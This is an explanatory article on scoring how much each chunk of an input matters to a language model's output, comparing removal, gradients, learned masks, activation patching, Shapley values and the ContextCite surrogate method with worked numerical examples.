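# Scoring the importance of input chunks for a language model's output: removal, gradients, learned masks and activation patching compared

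## What does it mean to score the chunks of an input for a single number?

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Input attribution means working out how much each part of the text mattered for a particular output. For long inputs, the natural unit is the chunk, a contiguous piece of text such as a sentence, a paragraph, a retrieved document or a step of written reasoning. Each chunk gets one score. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used such scores to check a model's statements, cut a long input down to its useful parts before asking the question again, and find text that an attacker had planted to control the answer.

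To measure how much each chunk of an input matters, people usually reduce the output to one number, the scalar target, and give each chunk an attribution score for its importance to that number. Much of what goes wrong when people interpret these scores comes from choices they made before computing them, mainly which number to explain and what to hold constant.

### From text to logits

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer, the standard design for large language models, as a row of parallel columns, one for each token. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training, and combines it with information about the token's position. The columns then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones.

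Each column carries a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, and every layer reads it and adds to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and whatever the layers below have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a channel that all the layers communicate through and that does no processing of its own.

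A layer has a feedforward part, which processes each position separately, and an attention part, which is the only part that brings in information from other positions. At each position, attention computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from their residual streams, and adds the result to the position's own stream. In a model that writes from left to right, attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. A sentence near the start of the input can therefore affect the answer only if attention carries information from its positions to the place where the answer begins, either directly or through positions in between. After a few layers, some of a chunk's content may sit at positions that belong to later chunks.

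At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Token a gets the probability p(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(k), where z(a) is the logit of token a and the sum runs over every token k in the vocabulary. To generate text, the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the input and repeats the computation.

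### Which number?

When the output is a response R of several tokens, the common target is its summed log-probability. With C for the context and Q for the question,

log p(R | C, Q) = Σ log p(rₜ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁).

Suppose the response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The whole response has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02. If deleting one paragraph lowers the first token's probability to 0.05 and leaves the other two unchanged, the log-probability falls to −3.32, and the paragraph's score is the difference, 2.30. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) scores single prompt words this way, removing each in turn and measuring the change in the log-probability of the entire generated response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain one statement inside a longer answer by summing only the log-probabilities of that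 statement's tokens, each still conditional on the response so far.

The response stays fixed while the input changes. The experimenter appends the original response to the altered input and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that response, without letting the model choose new ones. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as coercing the model to include the original tokens. If the model wrote a new response after every deletion, each run would end in a different text, and there would be no common number to compare. Two texts can also differ because of random sampling, or differ in wording but agree in substance. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that regenerating answers a different question. It shows what the model would have written without a given paragraph, which is also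 worth knowing, but which a drop in log-probability can't show. In the example above, the probability of the response fell from 36% to 3.6%, and neither figure indicates what the model would have written instead.

When the response is held fixed, its earlier tokens remain in the input as the model predicts the later ones, and they are often the best clue available. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" are highly predictive of the token "noir", but someone asking where the blackness came from needs the answer "black". Nguyen measured this effect on 120 short factual questions using integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. When the model's own earlier tokens could receive a score, they received 29% of the total, while the question received 25%. Nguyen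 uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such a result as proof that the prompt hardly mattered. Preventing those tokens from receiving a score also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.63, where 1 means identical order.

When the model is choosing between two answers, the difference between their logits is often a better target. The softmax divides by the same sum for every token, so z(a) − z(b) equals log p(a) − log p(b), and anything that raises both logits equally cancels. For example, an instruction to reply yes or no at the end of an input greatly raises the probability of "yes", so it would score high if "yes" were the target. It raises "no" about as much, so it should score close to zero when the target is the difference, leaving the chunks that bear on which answer is right.

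*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) showed the same thing at the level of words. GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Methods that explain "barking" alone usually give the highest score to the word just before it, "from", which mostly determines the grammar. For the same model, input and output, the contrastive version highlighted "dog" when explaining "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when explaining "barking" rather than "walking".

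The scale of the number also affects how the chunks rank. Nguyen explained the same output token's logit, log-probability and probability, and the three rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62. This is partly because integrated gradients collects gradients at many intermediate inputs, where the probability differs. Deleting one chunk at a time must give the same ranking for probability and log-probability, because the logarithm preserves order, but the logit can still rank the chunks differently. Nguyen measured only scores for single tokens, and sums over whole sentences may be steadier.

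Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare these targets in detail and trust the logit difference most where they conflict. They object that probability depends exponentially on the logits, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Log-probability is better, but it flattens out once the answer is nearly certain. The logit difference can also mislead, because an intervention that damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement, so they suggest checking the two answers' logits separately.

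The choice of target number can reverse a finding. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swapped internal activations in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts about a named subject. With one way of corrupting the input, the summed effects at the last token of the subject's name were 1.74 times those at its middle tokens when the target was probability, but 0.77 times when the target was the logit difference.

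The target does not have to be a word the model writes. For a classifier, it can be the log-probability of the chosen class. It can also be the output of a probe, a small model, usually linear, trained to read a property such as sentiment from the internal activations. The scores then concern what the network represents at that point, whether or not it shows up in the text. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) applies a single gradient method to three targets: the logit of one token, the direction in which the whole predicted distribution is most sensitive, and the model's confidence. The second suits translation, where many next words would be acceptable and explaining one of them is arbitrary.

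### Chunks, and the function f(v)

Scoring also requires deciding where one chunk ends and the next begins. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, which an off-the-shelf tool finds, and note that documents, paragraphs or single words would also work. Others cut text into passages of a fixed number of tokens. Larger chunks take less compute to test and are easier to read, but a high score for a page doesn't show which sentence is responsible. Smaller chunks may separate a claim from the clause that qualifies it, or a pronoun from the name it refers to.

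Let d be the number of chunks, and let v be a list of d entries, each 1 if its chunk is present and 0 if it is absent. Then f(v) is the value of the scalar target when the model receives only the chunks marked 1. The question usually stays in every run and has no entry in v. This notation comes from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who let f be the probability of the original response, but f can be any scalar target. With three chunks, f(1,1,1) is the target on the full input, f(0,0,0) is the target with no context, and f(1,1,1) − f(1,0,1) is the leave-one-out score of the middle chunk.

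An attribution method reduces the values of f for all possible lists v to d numbers, one per chunk. Three chunks give eight values of f. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, whose context has 98 sentences and so about 3 × 10²⁹ possible lists. They sampled 32 of these to fit a simple linear approximation. If chunks act independently, so that f(v) is a constant plus one fixed amount for each chunk present, the d numbers describe the chunks' effects completely. Otherwise they leave out some information, and what they leave out depends on the method.

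A scoring method must also define what a zero in v means. It can mean that the chunk's text is deleted or that other text replaces it. Some methods also let the entries of v take any value between 0 and 1, which mixes the real input with a reference input that stands for absence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey such definitions and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a score has a meaning only relative to them. This seems right, and it means the question "which chunk mattered most?" is incomplete until we specify what the chunk's absence would look like.

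### Cause and support

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two senses in which people use the word "attribution". Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, as a footnote does. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce it. The paper defines contributive attribution for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the idea to the context, where the comparison only requires running the same model again. Corroborative attribution doesn't depend on the model, because the same sources would support a sentence whichever model wrote it.

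Corroborative and contributive methods give different results when a model misreads its source. Suppose a report states that a drug "missed its main goal in patients over 65", and the model writes that the drug failed in all patients. Nothing in the report supports that claim, so a corroborative search finds no source for it. A contributive method should give the sentence about older patients a high score, because without it the model would have been much less likely to make the claim. The high score doesn't mean that the sentence supports the claim, but it helps a reader find the sentence that the model misread.

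A low score can mean either that a chunk is irrelevant or that it repeats something the model already learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation page which correctly says that the function df.append() works in version 1 of the programming library pandas. The page supports the model's answer, but if the model learned the same fact in training, deleting the page changes almost nothing, so the page scores near zero. To test how much this matters, they compared the rankings that four attribution methods produced on a base model and on a copy fine-tuned on some of the source documents. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most.

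Trinh and colleagues regard the shift as a failure, since the chunk contains the same knowledge either way. That follows if the scores are meant to track knowledge, but if they are meant to track causes, a lower score after fine-tuning can be correct because the text now affects the output less. All four families of methods below are contributive.

### Four families of methods

Removal methods delete, blank or replace a chunk and measure the change in the scalar target. This shows how likely the same output would have been without that chunk. Gradient methods differentiate the target with respect to the input embeddings. This shows how fast the target would change if a chunk's embeddings changed slightly or, with integrated gradients, how the change builds up between a reference input and the real one.

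Learned masks give each chunk a weight between 0 and 1 and use optimisation to find a small set of chunks that is enough to preserve the target, or a small set whose removal destroys it. Activation patching runs the model on two versions of the input, copies internal activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the target changes. When applied at a chunk's positions, it shows the layers at which those positions carry information that differs between the two versions and affects the output.

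## What does removing a chunk measure?

Removal is the most direct of the four families, and its score is a single subtraction. It is hard to choose what to put in the chunk's place, and to interpret a small difference when the model could have answered without the chunk.

### The leave-one-out score

As before, the response R stays fixed while the context C changes. One run gives the log-probability of R with the full context and the question Q, and another gives it with chunk cᵢ left out. The score is the first value minus the second:

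sᵢ = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without cᵢ, Q).

Each chunk goes back in before the next one is removed, so scoring d chunks takes d + 1 runs, including one on the full input. This is slow for long inputs, but faster approximations exist.

Suppose three sentences precede a question about the year a bridge opened, and the model answers "1932". The log-probability of this answer is −1.2 with all three sentences present, −1.3 without the first, −4.2 without the second and −0.9 without the third. Subtracting each of the last three values from the first gives scores of 0.1, 3.0 and −0.3. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so a score of 3.0 means that the answer was about 20 times as likely with the second sentence as without it (e³ ≈ 20). The negative score means that the third sentence made the answer less likely, perhaps because it mentions another year. Removing it raises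 the probability of "1932" from 30% to 41%.

Each score measures the effect of removing one chunk while keeping all the others. A chunk containing an important fact can therefore score close to zero if another chunk repeats that fact.

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier was locating the object in a picture or just using the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and monitored the classifier's output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used a similar method on text models in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measuring the effect of erasing input words, hidden units or single dimensions of a word's vector. They also used reinforcement learning to look for the smallest set of words whose erasure would change a decision, which is close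 to what learned masks do now.

People were already varying the filler by then. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions that Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with a patch of random pixels in 2014. Text offers more options, and the choice of filler slightly changes what removal measures.

### Ways to make a chunk absent

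The simplest option is to delete the chunk's tokens and close the gap. If the chunk is a whole sentence or paragraph, the remaining text is usually readable. But everything after the gap moves closer to the start of the input, a later "it" may lose the noun it refers to, and two passages that were far apart become adjacent. These shifts can affect the output by themselves. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) moved a block of useful examples around inside a prompt and found that the accuracy of every model they tested depended on the block's position. Deleting an irrelevant paragraph between a fact and the question could therefore make the answer more likely, which would give the paragraph a negative score because of the space it took up.

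Blocking attention avoids the shift by leaving the chunk's tokens in place but preventing every other position from attending to them. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) removes tokens this way because deletion would change token positions and require retokenizing the text. For chunk scores, the block has to apply to every later position from the first layer on. If it applied only to the answer's positions, they could still get the chunk's content from later chunks that had attended to it. Blocking also leaves a gap of inaccessible positions, which the model would not normally encounter in training.

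The experimenter can also keep the positions by replacing each token in the chunk with a placeholder, a special token that stands for a blank or an unknown word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" with a mask token in the sentence "He is a green hand", and describes this as removing the word's meaning without introducing off-distribution artefacts. The experiments below give good reason to doubt that claim.

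Ordinary replacement text looks more natural, but the score then depends on the replacement's content. In the bridge example, we could legitimately replace the second sentence with one about the bridge's colour or one that gives its opening year as 1951. The colour sentence leaves the context without a date, so the score is close to measuring the effect of the date's absence. The 1951 sentence introduces a conflicting date, which will usually lower the probability of "1932" much more.

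The last option is to average over many texts that could replace the chunk. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two such averages. A marginal average draws replacements regardless of the rest of the input, so a recipe might replace a chunk of a report about bridges. A conditional average draws only replacements that fit the remaining text. The two averages agree when the parts of the input are independent, but the sentences of a document rarely are.

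*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* computes the conditional average exactly for a single token. A left-to-right model gives the probability of a token from the text before it, but the average needs the probability B(t) that token t fills the gap given the text on both sides. Bayes' rule supplies it: B(t) is proportional to the probability of t after the earlier text, times the probability of the later text once t is in place. The probability of the response with the token unknown is then

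D = Σ B(t) · p(R | prompt with t in the gap),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the score is log p(R | prompt) − log D.

The original token is one of the candidates in this sum, which limits the score. If B gives it a weight of 0.95, D is at least 0.95 times the response's original probability, so the score can't exceed −log 0.95, or about 0.05. A word that is easy to predict from its neighbours therefore scores near zero even when the answer depends on it. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the information that only this word supplies, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which words the answer depends on.

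Computing the exact sum is also infeasible for chunks. One token has as many alternatives as there are entries in the vocabulary, and a 20-token sentence has that number to the twentieth power. Applying the idea to sentences would require sampling replacements from a text generator. The paper tests seven short prompts on eight models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

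An altered input can be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing content, the unusual input that remains, or both, and the score does not separate these effects.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show the problem with a brain scan. A classifier correctly reported a tumour, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the picture and left the tumour visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on altered and on original inputs. If removal were neutral, the frequencies should match.

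With images, the bias can sometimes be avoided. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that it disappeared when a vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, didn't receive the removed patches. Text seems to be harder. Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions, removing words by replacing them with nonsense words, dropping them or blocking attention to them. They also ran similar tests on images and tables of data. They found that replacement strategies were inconsistent across these tests, and point out that all three ways of removing text are sensitive to position.

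Their own remedy corrects the output rather than the input. It multiplies the logits by a matrix W and adds a vector b, both fitted so that predictions on altered inputs match predictions on the originals. This takes little compute for a question with a handful of answer options. For free text, W would need an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, or ten billion entries for a vocabulary of 100,000, unless its form were restricted. I also expect some overcorrection, because the fit does not separate skew caused by the input's strangeness from skew caused by lost information.

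Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual altered text is for a left-to-right language model. They took sentences from film reviews, used attribution methods to pick the most important 10% to 50% of the tokens, and removed those tokens in several ways. An altered sentence counted as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. They tested two versions of the small open model Gemma-2b, one that follows general instructions and one that they had fine-tuned on the reviews. The ranges below cover three attribution methods.

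| Alteration | Off-distribution, general model | Off-distribution, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the tokens | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| "Unknown word" token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Blocking attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Rewriting by another model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

Nearly every sentence with placeholders was off-distribution for the general model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked attribution methods by how little text had to change before the model's answer flipped. All the alterations gave similar rankings for the fine-tuned model, but for the general model, only the rankings from the rewriting models agreed well with one another.

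These figures probably overstate the problem for chunks, because deleting one paragraph out of twenty leaves the rest intact, while scattered gaps break a short sentence. The rewritten text is fluent but not neutral, since Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained the rewriting models to produce text that would change the answer. For sentences and paragraphs, plain deletion looks like the best default. Deleting an irrelevant nearby chunk of similar length roughly shows how much of a score comes from the disturbance alone.

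### Are mask tokens neutral?

A masked diffusion language model writes by filling in mask tokens, often many at a time, instead of adding words from left to right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the mask token in such a model becomes a learned representation of having no information at that position. It says left-to-right models have no equivalent, because they never learned to treat padding or an embedding of zeros as missing information.

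Piskorz and colleagues found that masks can still affect diffusion models considerably. In their tests, the model had to use examples to work out a rule, such as choosing the adjective from three words, and apply it to a new case. Ten examples followed the rule and 40 came from a different task. The answer was one token long, so it needed only one mask token, but the researchers appended more and ignored what the model filled in for the extras.

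With LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, the extra masks lowered accuracy by up to 23 percentage points for the base version and 27 for the instruction-tuned version. Repeated dots in the same place lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points, so repetition explains only part of the loss. The loss generally grew with the number of irrelevant examples in the prompt, as one would expect if the masks interfere with reading the context.

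This is good evidence that a token can carry no content and still change how a model uses everything around it, but the finding may not carry over to placeholders in ordinary models. A diffusion model is trained to fill in masks, so a row of them after the question signals a long answer. An ordinary model has no such association. Dream, a diffusion model that started from the weights of an ordinary one, lost only 6 to 8 points with about 20 masks, and dots had a similar effect on it. Piskorz and colleagues also put the masks after the question, where the answer goes, whereas a removal score would put them in place of an earlier chunk. Finally, briefly fine-tuning LLaDA to give the same answer regardless of the number of masks removed most of the effect.

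So the main evidence against using placeholders in ordinary models comes from the Gemma results, where the token causes problems because it is unusual input for the model. Both sets of results give reason not to assume by default that a mask acts like empty space.

### When the model already knows the content

Even perfectly clean removal gives a low score to a chunk that repeats information the model learned in training. For example, if a passage says that a spacecraft launched in 1997, a model that already learned the date might give "1997" a probability of 0.98 with the passage and 0.90 without it. The leave-one-out score is then log(0.98/0.90), or about 0.09.

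Trinh and colleagues deliberately created this situation by fine-tuning models on some of the source documents. They gave each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity a context of six segments, three from documents used for fine-tuning and three from documents left out of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance and smoothed the six shuffled segments into one continuous text.

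The three models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, clearly learned from the fine-tuning. With no context, Llama's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

They tested four attribution methods:

- AttriBoT approximates the leave-one-out score.
- ContextCite deletes random sets of segments and fits a linear surrogate model to the resulting log-probabilities.
- TracLLM repeatedly halves the context and keeps the most promising parts, using both the loss when a part disappears and the gain when it is the only context.
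- TokenShapley compares the model's hidden states at the response with those at each context token. Trinh and colleagues count it among the removal methods, but its scores don't come from drops in log-probability.

After fine-tuning, scores from the three methods that use log-probabilities shifted downwards, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. The order of the segments changed under all four methods. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the three models, where 1 means identical and two random orders of six segments would score about 0.33. Agreement was lowest for AttriBoT and TracLLM on Qwen3 8B, where the old ranking was almost no better than a random order at predicting the new one.

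I don't think stored knowledge has to explain all of the change in rankings. The experiment did not include a copy fine-tuned on unrelated text, which would have shown how much rankings change after any fine-tuning. The two versions of a model may also have answered some questions differently, and scores for different answers need not agree. The downward shift in the scores is easier to attribute to what the models had learned.

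Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could tell the two kinds of segment apart. They kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context but the base model did not. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a segment "context" if it had more than an equal share of the total positive score, and "stored knowledge" otherwise. For the other two methods, the label also depended on how well the model could recover the answer without context. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

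Removal probably couldn't have done better here, because the fine-tuned model can answer the selected questions without context. Deleting any segment should therefore change little, whichever documents it came from. The labels also record whether a segment was in the fine-tuning data, not whether the model read the answer from it. The model may still read the answer from a segment it was fine-tuned on, or already know a fact stated in a segment it wasn't fine-tuned on. The experiment does show that these scores don't identify where knowledge came from, so using them as evidence of origin is a mistake.

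### Should the score stay the same?

Trinh and colleagues count the shift as a failure because they assume a segment's score should stay the same after the model has learned its content.

They build the premise into their overall metric. Half of the metric scores accuracy on the base model, combining how much of the context's benefit remains when only the top segments are kept with how much is lost when they are removed. The other half measures how closely the rankings before and after fine-tuning agree. On Qwen3 8B, using the top three segments, TracLLM scored higher than TokenShapley on the accuracy half (0.65 to 0.53), but TokenShapley scored higher overall (0.47 to 0.45) because its rankings changed less after fine-tuning.

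A defender of removal would reply that the score measures a causal effect, so it should fall when deletion has less effect. Trinh and colleagues themselves call the score a property of the context and the model as a pair. If a model gets 96.8% of the questions right with no context, deleting a segment can't lower its accuracy much, and a score that stayed high would overstate the effect. The lower score is therefore correct for anyone who wants to predict what deletion will do, for instance to shorten a prompt.

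I find this convincing, but a low score doesn't show that the fine-tuned model relies on the text less, because a model may use a passage that it doesn't need.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) provides the best evidence on this point. The researchers found a date or other number that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, changed it to a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model had followed the text if it repeated the false value, and had answered from memory if it gave the original one.

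Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 claims, and in 191 of these (87%) it followed the altered passage anyway. For the 205 claims where it couldn't produce the value, it followed the passage 97% of the time. Knowing the answer reduced reliance on the text, as the defender says, but only by about ten percentage points. This comparison is only approximate because the two groups contain different questions, rather than the same questions before and after the model learned the answers.

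In the spacecraft example, changing the passage to say 2003 might lower the probability of "1997" from 0.98 to 0.10. The score for that change would be log(0.98/0.10), or about 2.3, compared with 0.09 for deletion. According to Abbas and colleagues, deletion removes support for every possible date, so the model relies on memory, while an altered passage makes it choose between two dates.

They also tested directly whether removal scores can tell if an answer came from memory or from context. They measured how often a method ranks a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. Leave-one-out scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. The best signals averaged 0.79. They compared the model's predictions at the disputed token alone, with and without the whole context. Even these signals mostly detected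 whether the model knew the value, and for Qwen2.5-7B their score fell to 0.65 among claims it knew.

Altering the text is also an imperfect test of whether the model uses it. The result depends on the replacement. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. An early version of the test also left the true date in some passage titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. Finally, a model that follows a passage when it conflicts with memory might still answer from memory when the two agree. The experiment can't detect this because both sources then give the same answer.

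*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) gets cleaner labels by building examples in which only one source is available, either the context or the model's stored knowledge. This design excludes the disputed examples, in which both are available.

Leave-one-out measures how much the response depended on the chunk, and that dependence falls when the model learns the fact, so the premise that a score should stay the same fails for this method. The premise may come closer to holding for a score that measures whether the model follows the text. Trinh and colleagues could test this by changing facts in their segments instead of deleting the segments, and checking whether the fine-tuned models follow the changes as often as the base models do.

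To help interpret low scores, the experimenter can remove the entire context and record the log-probability of the response given the question alone. If it barely falls, the model could have produced the response without any of the chunks, so even relevant chunks can be expected to score low. If it falls a long way although every leave-one-out score is close to zero, the response does need the context, so stored knowledge can't explain the low scores. The chunks must be able to stand in for one another.

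## What happens when chunks repeat or depend on each other?

If a report gives a bridge's opening year twice, each mention has a leave-one-out score close to zero, because deleting one leaves the other. The scores are too high when the answer needs two sentences together, such as one naming the bridge's engineer and another giving the engineer's birthplace. Deleting either one loses the answer, so each sentence gets full credit for it.

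The inputs that people want to explain often contain repetition. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested the effect of repetition on 157 facts from long documents by masking the passage labelled as the source, its copies, or all of them at once. The difference due to redundancy was above 22 percentage points in every test, while masking random lines of the same area caused changes of only 3.7% to 10.1%.

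The paper also tested an existing filter that masks each element of a page in turn, picks the one whose masking makes the answer least likely, and discards ambiguous cases. The filter kept 78 of the 115 questions (68%) whose fact had no copy, but only 11 of the 30 (37%) whose fact had a copy. A test set built with such a filter will therefore contain too few repeated facts, which makes removal look more reliable than it is.

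### Two chunks, A and B

Let the scalar target be 1 if the model gives the answer and 0 if it doesn't. If either chunk A or chunk B is enough for the answer, deleting just one leaves the target at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. If the answer needs both chunks, deleting either one lowers the target to 0, so both scores are 1. These scores add up to 2, although deleting the whole context lowers the target by only 1.

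The Shapley value avoids both errors by averaging. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. To apply it here, start with no chunks, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much the target rises when each one goes in. A chunk's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. With d chunks, and f(S) for the target when only the chunks in the set S are present,

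φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where |S| is the number of chunks in S and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain chunk i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the chunks in S come before chunk i.

A chunk's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the target when added, taken over every order of adding the chunks. With two chunks there are only two orders. If either chunk suffices, the first one added raises the target by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If the answer needs both, the first adds nothing and the second raises the target by 1, so each also gets 0.5. In every order the rises add up to the difference between the full context and no context, so the Shapley values do too. Repeated chunks therefore no longer score zero, and chunks that depend on each other are no longer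 double counted.

A reader can't tell from scores of 0.5 and 0.5 whether deleting one of the two chunks would leave the effect intact or remove it entirely. Two chunks that each independently contributed half of the effect would also get these scores.

Exact Shapley values also require computing the target for every possible set of chunks. Five chunks have 32 sets and 20 have about a million, so exact values are infeasible for the 98 sentences of the Antarctica example.

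### Surrogate models and ContextCite

A surrogate model estimates the chunks' effects from a small sample of those sets. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the best-known version, LIME, in 2016. It makes many altered copies of an input by removing random parts, runs the model on each copy, and fits a sparse linear model that predicts the output from which parts are present. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each part's score is its weight in the fitted linear model.

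For A and B, we can fit a linear model to all four possible inputs, counting each equally. The weight of A is then the average target with A minus the average target without it. This is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if either chunk suffices, and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 if the answer needs both. B has the same weight, so the linear fit gives the same scores as the Shapley value. The two fits differ only in their constant term, which is 0.25 when either chunk suffices and −0.25 when both are needed, and this term is not part of any chunk's score.

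With more chunks, the two methods give different scores. If five chunks state the same fact and any one suffices, each has a Shapley value of 0.2. A linear fit over uniformly sampled sets gives each a weight of 1/16, or about 0.06, because a copy matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in one set in 16. Game theorists call this weight the Banzhaf value.

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is a surrogate model of this kind for generated text. It works as follows:

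1. Draw n lists v at random, keeping each chunk with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. For each list, delete the absent chunks and compute p, the probability of the original response or of one statement in it.
3. Convert each p to y = log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Find the weights w and the constant b that minimise Σ (yⱼ − b − w·vⱼ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|, where w·vⱼ is the sum of the weights of the chunks present in run j. The weights are the attribution scores.

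Step 3 applies the logit transform, which converts the probability p of the response into its log-odds, y. These log-odds are different from the raw token scores that section 1 called logits. They are a more natural target for a linear model than probabilities, because a linear model can predict any number and probabilities lie between 0 and 1. When p is small, y is almost equal to log p. A weight of 3 means that including the chunk multiplied the odds of the response by about 20, on average over the sampled contexts.

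Step 4 is a regression method called LASSO. The term λ Σ |wᵢ| penalises large weights and pushes the weights of unimportant chunks to exactly zero. Larger values of λ leave fewer chunks with a nonzero weight.

### How 32 runs can serve for 98 sentences

Ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs to determine 98 weights and a constant. For ContextCite, 32 can be enough because most sentences have almost no effect on a given statement. Each sentence has its own random pattern of presence and absence across the runs, and LASSO selects a few patterns that together account for the changes in y.

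In the Antarctica example, the response depended mainly on two sentences. The 32 results therefore fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present. Removing both changed the log-odds by roughly the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

In sparse regression theory, the number of runs needs to grow only as k log d, where k is the number of chunks that matter and d is the total number of chunks. Going from 98 sentences to 196 raises log d by just 15%. The theory gives only this growth rate. The figure of 32 runs comes from experiments, where it was enough to match or beat simpler methods.

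The evidence for sparsity is weaker when a text repeats information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found few relevant sentences even in long contexts, but they counted a sentence as relevant only if deleting it alone changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. This leave-one-out test would miss any sentence whose content is closely repeated elsewhere in the context.

They do warn that a linear surrogate may fail when many chunks contain the same information, and suggest keeping a few runs out of the fit to check its predictions, but this check may not reveal the problem. If five sentences state the same fact, a random context has a 1/32 chance of lacking all five. There is a 36% chance that none of the 32 runs lacks all five. The fit is then based on no evidence that the fact matters, and a few extra random contexts will probably not provide any. The run with no context,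 which the previous section recommended for interpreting low scores, is more useful here because it always lacks every copy.

### The price of averaging

A context that keeps each of 98 sentences with probability 1/2 has 49 sentences on average, and more than 95% of such contexts have between 39 and 59. None of the 32 runs is therefore likely to look much like the real input, so the score measures a chunk's average effect in contexts that lack about half of the text.

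This matters when predicting the effect of a single deletion. If either of two chunks is enough to produce the answer, the correct prediction is the leave-one-out score of 0, not 0.5. If the answer needs four sentences together, deleting any one of them from the real input would destroy it. But a uniform linear fit gives each sentence a weight of only 1/8, because the other three are all present in just one set out of eight.

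Random halving also breaks many links between sentences at once, such as those between pronouns and the names they refer to, while leave-one-out breaks only the links to the one sentence it removes.

Kernel SHAP, another surrogate, estimates Shapley values by regression and gives the most weight to contexts that are nearly full or nearly empty. With 98 chunks, the total weight on contexts containing 97 chunks is about 25 times the total weight on those containing 49.

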